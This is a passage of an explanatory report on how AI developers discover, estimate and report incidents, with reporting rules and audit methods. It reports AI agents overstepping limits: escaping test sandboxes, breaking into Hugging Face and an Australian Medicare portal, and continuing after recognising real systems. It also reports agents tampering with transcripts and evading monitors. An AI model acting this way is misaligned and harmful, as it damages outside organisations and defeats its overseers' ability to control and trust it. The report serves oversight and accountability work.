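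Social media can serve as an informal version of such a system. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, users posted conversations in which ChatGPT supported conspiracy theories or encouraged them to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI would not have discovered the problem without these posts. But this fault was unusually easy to publicise because it seemed to affect everybody and the conversations were often funny or alarming. Posts about a fault that affects a small group of people, or that takes long to explain, may never spread.

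Posted conversations are an unrepresentative sample of how people use a system. Some users provoked ChatGPT to see what it would say, for example by asking for monologues by unpleasant fictional characters. A person who posts a screenshot can also leave out the instructions that produced the answer.

Researchers can still learn from what people post. Dai and colleagues report an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT that found posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted this growth almost as it happened. The researchers could not tell what share of ChatGPT's users used it in these ways, or whether the new model caused the growth.

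### Estimating the cases nobody reported

A retailer with two ways of finding wrong refusals can estimate how many it has missed from how many cases were found both ways. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch suggests what share of the population they caught the first time.

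Suppose customers report 60 wrong refusals, a separate review of the logs finds 40, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The log review found 12 of the 60 cases that customers reported, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all wrong refusals, its 40 cases are a fifth of the total:

Estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), so if the estimated total of 200 is right, about 112 wrong refusals appear on neither list. Because only 12 cases appear on both, chance alone could move that estimate by roughly 80 in either direction.

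The retailer also has to match the lists correctly. If staff recognise only six of the 12 matches because the complaints and logs use different case numbers, the estimate doubles to 400. If ten of the complaints outside those 12 matches concern refusals that were correct, the estimate should be 50 × 40 / 12, or about 167.

A more serious problem is that the two channels may not be independent. The method assumes that a case customers report is as likely as any other to turn up in the log review. If the overlap is k times as large as it would be under independence, the estimate will be the true total divided by k.

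Suppose there are really 400 wrong refusals. In 100 of them, the log shows an obvious mistake, such as a deadline counted from the order date. The other 300 look correct in the log. The log review finds 40 of the obvious mistakes and none of the others. Customers also spot the obvious mistakes more easily, so they report 30 of those 100 and 30 of the other 300. Since customers reported 30% of the obvious mistakes, they probably reported about 12 of the 40 that the log review found. The retailer has the same numbers as before (60 reported by customers, 40 found by the log review and 12 found by both), so it again estimates 200 wrong refusals, half the real number.

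The error arises because both channels favour the same cases. If customers had been equally likely to report either kind, they would have reported 15% of each, and the overlap would have been six. The estimate would then have been 60 × 40 / 6 = 400, which is correct even though the log review can't find any of the 300 hidden cases.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. For example, reviewers might skip sessions with open complaints because another team is handling them, which would make the overlap too small. If there were really 200 wrong refusals and the overlap fell from 12 to 6, the estimate would be 400.

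Public incident databases are a poor choice for this method. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news coverage, so they probably miss many of the same events, which would make the estimate of missing incidents too low. Comparing the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker would be even worse. The tracker takes its incidents from that database, so every one would match and the estimate would be zero.

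The retailer can avoid the problem by choosing one of its two samples at random. Suppose it re-examines 400 of its 4,000 refusals, as in an earlier example, but picks them at random and finds that 40 were wrong. If customers had reported six of those 40, the estimate is again 60 × 40 / 6, or 400. The health inspectors used a similar design when they checked a random sample of patients against the hospitals' reports.

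The random sample gives that total by itself, without capture-recapture. Comparing the sample with the complaints adds an estimate that customers report about 15% of wrong refusals. The retailer could use that figure to interpret complaints in later months, as long as customers stay about equally likely to complain. But with only six matches, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, so 60 complaints could mean anywhere from 200 to 1,000 wrong refusals.

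## From event to discovery to notice: agent incidents and reporting deadlines

A developer may learn of a harm months after it happens, and may then take weeks to tell anyone. The discovery delay is the time from an event until the developer knows about it, and the notice delay is the time from then until the developer tells those affected.

Suppose a faulty update on 1 March makes the refund agent wrongly refuse refunds to two customers a day. The developer finds the fault on 1 May and tells the retailer on 15 May, and the retailer switches the agent off that day. The discovery delay is 61 days and the notice delay is 14, so the agent has wrongly refused about 150 customers. If the developer had told the retailer immediately, the agent would still have wrongly refused about 122.

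Discovery delay and notice delay are worth measuring separately because they usually have different causes. A long discovery delay suggests weak monitoring, while a long notice delay more often results from a decision to wait, such as until an investigation is finished or lawyers have been consulted.

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had reached systems or websites they shouldn't have. Dates below are from 2026 unless another year is given, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

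| Case | Event | When the developer found out | Who noticed first | When the developer told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 10 September |
| OpenAI and an unrequested file upload | October 2025 | 25 May | OpenAI | Public report on 16 September |
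| OpenAI and a German wiki | Before September | Weeks before it became public, according to Reuters | Outside researchers made it public | Public statement on 5 September |

These cases can't show how long discovery usually takes, because nobody can list the incidents that developers haven't found yet. Suppose ten incidents happen in January, and developers find five of them after a month and the other five after a year. Anyone who calculates the average delay in June will get one month, but the true average is six and a half months.

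### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model had carried out the attack.

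According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, but staff didn't yet connect this to the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

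OpenAI therefore discovered the intrusion nine days after it began, and told Hugging Face the same day. Until then, Hugging Face could see the damage but didn't know whose agents had caused it. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but was unaware of the damage. The alert on 19 July was not directly related to Hugging Face. If the agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face might itself have followed up the server name.

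An earlier Reuters story, which ran in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, gave a similar timeline based on people familiar with the investigation. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other sources said the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked her to describe them. OpenAI's technical report adds the earlier contact on 17 July. The two accounts agree on the main point, since OpenAI also dates the first evidence of its agents' possible involvement to 20 July.

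The nine-day figure depends on what counts as knowing about the incident. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

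Both warnings came before the Hugging Face intrusion, so neither told OpenAI about it. Measured from the intrusion, OpenAI was nine days late, but it had known for more than six weeks that its agents could get out. A developer that tracks only the discovery delay will miss failures like this, where staff see a problem and underestimate it. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

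### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI announced its role in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own security tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environments.

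The earliest incidents date to April, and Anthropic had found all three by Friday 24 July, the day after it started looking. Its longest discovery delay was therefore between 85 and 114 days. It notified the organisations three days later, on Monday 27 July. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if Anthropic had read 1,000 runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. It found them quickly because it knew from OpenAI's announcement to look for a model with internet access that it shouldn't have had. A search for one kind of failure doesn't reveal much about other kinds.

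In the four runs that affected the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company's systems as real and carried on anyway. Unlike the identical logs of the two refund requests, these logs contained enough evidence to see that something was wrong, but nobody had read it. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

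In another incident, a model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public software registry. PyPI's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. PyPI could protect its users without knowing who had uploaded the package, and it had no particular reason to suspect an AI developer's test.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

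On 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, and Information Age used them to compile a timeline.

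OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw, and took the portal offline that evening.

The flaw had therefore been open for at least 88 days after the agent used it. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the incident and at least 29 more to notify Services Australia, which took the portal offline five days later. During that time, any other attacker who found the flaw could have used it. If OpenAI had written to the agency as soon as it recorded the incident, and the agency had still taken five days, the portal could have been offline by about 17 August.

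OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address that Services Australia kept for security tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours, until their daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. A developer that has broken into a government system could reasonably phone, because a notice has little effect until it reaches someone who can act on it.

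Services Australia also had to check whether OpenAI's email described everything the agent had done. OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and officials rated the impact as low, but staff went through the agency's own logs anyway. They could do this because the agency still had logs from June.

### What made people look

Of the organisations whose systems the agents entered, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed by itself, and its detection led to most of the other discoveries. Its public statement prompted OpenAI to get in touch, and the two companies compared evidence and found that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to search for similar incidents. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the three organisations in Anthropic's case might still not know about theirs.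 Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security staff and models, and a small business is much less likely to spot an intrusion that lasts one weekend.

Irregular was also involved in cases at Google and Meta. Sabin mentions that Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened. If several developers use the same testing company, one faulty set-up can affect all of them. But that company can also warn its other clients as soon as one finds a problem.

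Outsiders can sometimes discover what an agent did without its developer's help. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in ten years and then roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

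Wikis keep a public record of every change, but most systems an agent can reach don't. Outsiders could therefore count the posts on DSEwiki but not the refusals in the refund agent's logs.

The longest discovery delay in the table came from a much smaller event. During a test in October 2025, an OpenAI model uploaded a file to a public website without asking, so that it would have something to cite. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date OpenAI discovered an upload of this kind, by a model that had been listing large lakes. If that was the October upload, it went unnoticed for about seven months. The harm was probably slight, but a model that does this might also upload sensitive data, such as a list of patients.

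### Internal runs and customer use

All five cases took place in tests, training or other internal runs, and none involved a customer using a released product. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off or left out some of the usual safeguards in the security tests to see what the models could do without them. The agent that entered the Medicare portal also lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes that the protections on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. So the five cases do not show how often customers' agents break into other people's systems.

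The discovery delays are relevant to customer use, though, because developers can monitor their own tests much more easily. They choose the task, own the computers, keep the full transcript and don't need permission to read it. None of that is guaranteed when a retailer runs the refund agent. The developer may have deleted the transcript after 30 days or never received it.

If developers took weeks or months to notice what was in records they already held, they will probably do no better with records they hold only in part. User complaints could offset this for a released product, while a test run may have nobody watching. Reuters' sources also say that OpenAI ran several fast-moving tests at the same time, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

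### OpenAI's reporting framework

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI has called its earlier incident disclosures "ad hoc". The company often waited until it had several incidents to put in one report, or added them to the documents that accompany a new model. After the wiki incident became public, it promised a set of rules, which it published on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incident reports. OpenAI uses "misalignment" broadly, for behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

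Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then look into what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and put the case on one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (Gulf News) describe these tracks.

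| Track | Which cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally involving other organisations | No fixed timetable |

The targets are much shorter than OpenAI's previous delays. Of the six incidents, it published those it discovered on 25 May after 114 days, one it discovered on 9 July after 69 days, and one it discovered on 9 August after 38 days. OpenAI will also now publish a report before it has fully fixed the behaviour. But how much sooner it publishes depends on when it starts counting. If the six days run from the decision to put a case on a track, they exclude the time OpenAI takes to reach that decision.

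The track without a timetable covers the cases that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI has confirmed that the Hugging Face incident would have been on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare incident probably would have been too. It wasn't among the six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. Two days later, a member of the Australian minister's staff, who had read about the tracks in the news, asked the agency whether the breach fell into one of the faster categories and whether OpenAI would announce it.

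There are good reasons to publish complicated cases slowly. If OpenAI had described the Medicare flaw while the portal was still online, it would have helped other attackers. The affected organisation may also want a delay. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Neither is a reason to delay telling the victim. Telling Services Australia privately on 12 August would have put nobody at risk, so it would make sense for a developer to set itself a short, fixed deadline for private notice and a flexible one for publication. OpenAI allows for an initial notice before an investigation ends, but also lets legal and security obligations delay the details.

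OpenAI decides which cases to publish. Employees whose calls for disclosure are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, which is useful but keeps the decision inside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that the reports do not show how common the behaviour is. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards.

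### What four sets of rules require

Governments have also set some reporting deadlines. The EU's AI Act has one for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU also has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can choose to sign, as OpenAI has. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, roughly the models that take the most computing power to train.

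| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after awareness; ten for a death; two for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
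| EU general-purpose AI code | Similar harms involving one of the most capable models, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Two days for infrastructure; five for a cybersecurity breach; ten for a death; 15 for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Underlying duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | 1 January 2026 |
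| New York RAISE Act | A similar list of critical safety incidents | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

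Nobody was hurt in any of the five cases, so deception of the developer is the only part of the California definition that seems likely to apply, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. The EU code fits the Hugging Face intrusion better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident fits neither that category nor the one for serious harm. The thousands of unwanted posts did very little harm because the website was abandoned, but they are an important warning about the model.

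The refund agent would probably fall outside all four sets of rules. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and hiring but not refunds, and losing $60 is not a critical safety incident. If the agent wrongly refused 400 customers, they would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

All four sets of rules also name a public authority as the recipient of reports. They don't set a deadline for telling the people affected, though other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, may. The developer of the agent that attacked Services Australia could therefore have met every deadline in the table without emailing the agency for months.

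### From logs to a report under the EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than the other rules in requiring the monitoring that comes before a report. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to reject job applicants. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the employer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor how the system performs. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer first, and then the authorities.

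Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for collecting and analysing data about the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from employers. Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents. An initial report can be incomplete, so the developer can meet the deadline before finishing its investigation.

Together these articles create a channel for incident information to reach developers, which most developers don't have now. An employer that learns of a serious incident must report it, and the developer must actively look for problems instead of waiting to be told. The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them by 16 months.

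Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough. If OpenAI had deleted the record of its October 2025 upload after six months, the record would have been gone in April 2026, before the company found the incident on 25 May. The record from the Medicare portal would still have been available. Six months is a minimum, and developers can keep logs longer if privacy law allows, but many will probably keep them only as long as required.

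### Whether the clock rewards not looking

The deadlines in the table all start when somebody becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or has reason to believe in it. One objection is that a company can avoid ever starting the clock by not looking. Consider two developers under a 15-day rule:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reads alerts every day | Waits for complaints |
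| Discovery delay | 5 days | 80 days |
| Time from discovery to report | 20 days | 10 days |
| Total | 25 days | 90 days |
| Legal position | Broke the rule | Obeyed it |

A notifies the authority more than two months sooner, but only A has broken the law. Organisations already have financial reasons not to check their past decisions, and this gives them a legal one.

The real cases fit the same pattern. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it found the incidents, which would easily meet a 15-day deadline, but the earliest incident was by then at least 88 days old. OpenAI would have missed that deadline, because it took at least 29 days after discovering the Medicare break-in to tell Services Australia. Yet Services Australia heard about the break-in 83 days after it happened, a shorter delay than for Anthropic's earliest incident.

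Starting the reporting deadline at the event would remove the advantage of not looking, but it would create a worse problem because developers could discover incidents whose deadlines had already passed. Under a rule of 15 days from the event, Anthropic would have been at least 70 days late when it discovered its earliest incident, and reporting it would have meant admitting an offence. A developer in that position would have a strong reason not to search old transcripts, and the searches of July and August 2026 uncovered most of these incidents. If the deadline starts at discovery, a company can at least search old transcripts without being punished for what it finds.

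Those searches are also weak evidence against the objection. Anthropic and OpenAI searched even though SB 53's reporting deadline, which runs from discovery, had been in force since January. But Anthropic searched because of another company's very public failure, and little of what the two companies found seems to have been reportable in California. A better test would be whether a developer searches when it expects to find something it must report and nobody is watching.

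Supporters of the current deadlines can reply that the law also requires companies to monitor, so a company that avoids looking is breaking a different rule. In the EU that is partly true. Article 72 calls for active, systematic data collection, and signatories to the general-purpose AI code are expected to look for incidents, including in outside sources such as news stories and social media. Article 73 also makes it harder to stay ignorant, because the reporting period can start when a deployer becomes aware of an incident. In California, the largest developers must publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting such incidents.

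These duties are much less precise than the deadlines. A regulator can check whether 15 days have passed, but Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, and sets no minimum detection rate or maximum discovery delay. Developer B's plan could be to collect complaints and review them every quarter, and an authority might struggle to prove that this was too little. The authority would also have no reason to inspect the plan until it learned about a missed incident some other way.

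The FAA's rule for pilots offers a compromise, because its ten-day limit can run from the date when a pilot should have learned of a violation. If the same wording applied to AI developers, a regulator could argue that an alert like OpenAI's on 27 June should have led the company to investigate further. Developer B would also have a reason to read its alerts. But it is hard to say what a developer should have learned from billions of runs, because AI developers lack the shared training and decades of practice that let courts judge what a competent pilot would have noticed.

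A simpler change would be to require every incident report to give the date of the event as well as the date of discovery. Authorities could then compare developers' discovery delays. A developer that regularly took three months to find incidents, when others took a week, would have to explain why. The comparison wouldn't catch a developer that never finds anything. It would also make a careful developer look worse for a while if it searched old records and found incidents from the previous year. Authorities could allow for that by treating incidents found in such searches separately.

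A duty to monitor logs also won't shorten the delay for harms that the logs don't show, such as the refund refused because of the driver's mistaken scan at the depot. Even if a reporting law covered refunds, the reporting period for that case wouldn't start until the customer complained or somebody checked where the van had been.

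## Third-party audits and outside investigators

A duty to monitor is hard to enforce if only the developer knows how well it monitors. Regulators and customers may therefore want an outsider to check. People tend to call any such check an audit, but the word covers at least three activities. In a process audit, the auditor checks that the developer has a working process for monitoring its system. In a records audit, the auditor reviews the developer's logs and documents. In an outcome audit, the auditor asks deployers and affected people what happened.

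In one example, a driver scanned a customer's kettle at the depot a week before delivering it, so her request appeared to arrive four days after the deadline and was refused. A process auditor would confirm that the developer keeps logs, runs a monitor and has somebody to read the alerts. A records auditor would see a late request and agree with the refusal. An outcome auditor could discover that the refusal was wrong by phoning the customer or asking the courier where the van had been.

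| Audit | What it could find in the refund case | Could the developer have found this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The monitor doesn't cover one retailer's sessions, or nobody has read its alerts since August | Yes, if it had checked |
| Records | The agent counts the deadline from the wrong date, or the developer's claim of a low error rate depends on 200 easy cases | Usually, though its staff may have missed it or played it down |
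| Outcome | Cracked kettles, bank disputes and customers who gave up | Only with help from deployers, banks or customers |

A process audit is the cheapest kind, and the auditor doesn't need to read anyone's messages. It can also reveal serious gaps, such as places where a company uses a model without monitoring it. This example comes from *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. But a good process doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's governance and documents. A retailer could meet the standard while its agent wrongly refused hundreds of customers.

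Auditors who examine a developer's records can challenge its conclusions as well as its data. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, using some non-public material, and originally concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. This doesn't mean the risk was high. Anthropic's staff could have noticed the weaknesses themselves, but people often judge their own arguments poorly.

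An outsider can also compare companies that don't share records with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An auditor working with all four might notice a shared fault, such as a flaw in a testing supplier's set-up, before any of the companies did.

### The case for relying on auditors

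If auditors are good enough, developers may not need to observe outcomes. An auditor with full access can see whatever the developer sees, a competent one can interpret it, and an independent one has no reason to hide bad news. As long as the evidence is in the records, the auditor should be able to establish whether the system did harm.

Auditors often lack the access this argument assumes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that a company's own teams may see everything inside a system, while trusted outside auditors typically get partial access and independent researchers can only send inputs and study the outputs. A researcher could send the refund agent the same complaint under twenty different names and see whether its decision changed. This could reveal discrimination, but not how many real customers the agent had refused.

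Better contracts, training and funding can improve auditors' access, competence and independence, but they can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded. If nobody inspected the kettles behind the retailer's 4,000 refusals, an auditor with full access to both companies' systems couldn't count the cracked ones any more than the retailer could.

Vadlamani and colleagues recognise that the true outcome may arrive late or never. They propose treating an audit as a statistical estimate of the risk that a system breaks a limit, such as a maximum rate of wrong refusals. Reporting this estimate would be more honest than reporting a pass or a fail, but it would still depend on what the auditor assumed about cases with missing outcomes.

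A good auditor can go beyond the records by phoning customers, inspecting goods and asking banks for data. She is then observing outcomes herself, which reviewing the records alone doesn't let her do. She may be better placed to do this than the developer. For example, a bank might share dispute records with an auditor bound by confidentiality but not with a retailer's software supplier.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

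The most detailed public example of a records audit followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they finished on 16 August.

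The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how well its safeguards worked and how well it responded. The investigators therefore didn't assess whether OpenAI's staff should have acted on the 27 June alert, even though it fell within the review period.

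OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had improvised, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigator should be able to run every model involved, search the models' training data, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

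The first set of transcripts shows why it matters who selects the evidence. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could miss agents whose part in it was less obvious. After the investigators noted gaps in their second draft, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these.

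To test whether this was enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of that activity. An auditor of the refund agent could similarly pick 100 payments from the retailer's accounts and check whether the developer's logs contain them all.

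The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to tamper with the record. The investigators found only small, obvious ones but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

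Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR is less confident in these findings than in its understanding of simpler incidents, but thinks the work would have been impossible in that time without AI.

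METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where its account says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Even an unpaid investigator can depend on a company for future invitations. METR admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

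### Planted test cases

An auditor can measure how well a monitor works by planting harmful cases in its input and counting how many it flags. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing outside evaluations to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Suppose the refund agent's developer claims that its monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions. The auditor writes 50 harmful sessions, mixes them with ordinary ones, and finds that the monitor flags 35 of the 50, a detection rate of 70%.

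Another 50 cases might give a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the share flagged, n is the number of planted cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an auditor plants 50 harmful cases and the monitor catches 35, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 81%, so the developer's claim of 90% is implausible for cases like these. If the monitor's flags had also led reviewers to 90 real harmful sessions, the true total at that detection rate would be about 129, with a range of 111 to 160. To measure the detection rate to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 320 planted cases.

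The result applies only to the kinds of case the auditor planted. Suppose the 50 sessions contained two kinds of mistake:

| Planted mistake | Planted | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises a refund and never pays it | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| The agent counts the deadline from the wrong date | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Both | 50 | 35 | 70% |

If nine in ten harmful sessions in real use involve a wrong date, the monitor will detect only about 37% of all harmful sessions. The auditor chose the proportion of each kind of mistake in the test, but possibly nobody knows the proportions in real use. Twenty cases are also too few to measure the detection rate for one kind of mistake precisely, and the true rate for wrong dates could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

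Planting test cases can't help much with harms that leave no trace in the log, such as refusals based on a false delivery scan. It would show the developer that its monitor can't detect these harms, but not how many there are.

An auditor has some advantages over a developer that tests its own monitor. She can plant mistakes that the developer's staff haven't thought of, without telling the people who review the alerts. She can then follow each case through the whole organisation and time each step. If she plants 50 sessions, the monitor flags 35, and reviewers confirm 28 and tell the retailer about 20, the overall success rate is 40%. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted cases so that nobody pays a fictitious customer or includes the cases in the monthly figures.

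An outsider can also test monitors by acting like a misbehaving model. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, evaded the company's existing monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

### Audits that start from outcomes

In a paper published by the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade. Researchers have identified 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

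In a clear example of an outcome audit, LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's national rural employment programme, which relied on the country's digital identity system. It documented delays and rejected payments and broke them down by caste. The researchers could learn a lot about how the system treated people from the payment records alone. Refunds would be harder to audit this way, because a refused refund may be correct, whereas a rejected wage payment is usually a problem in itself.

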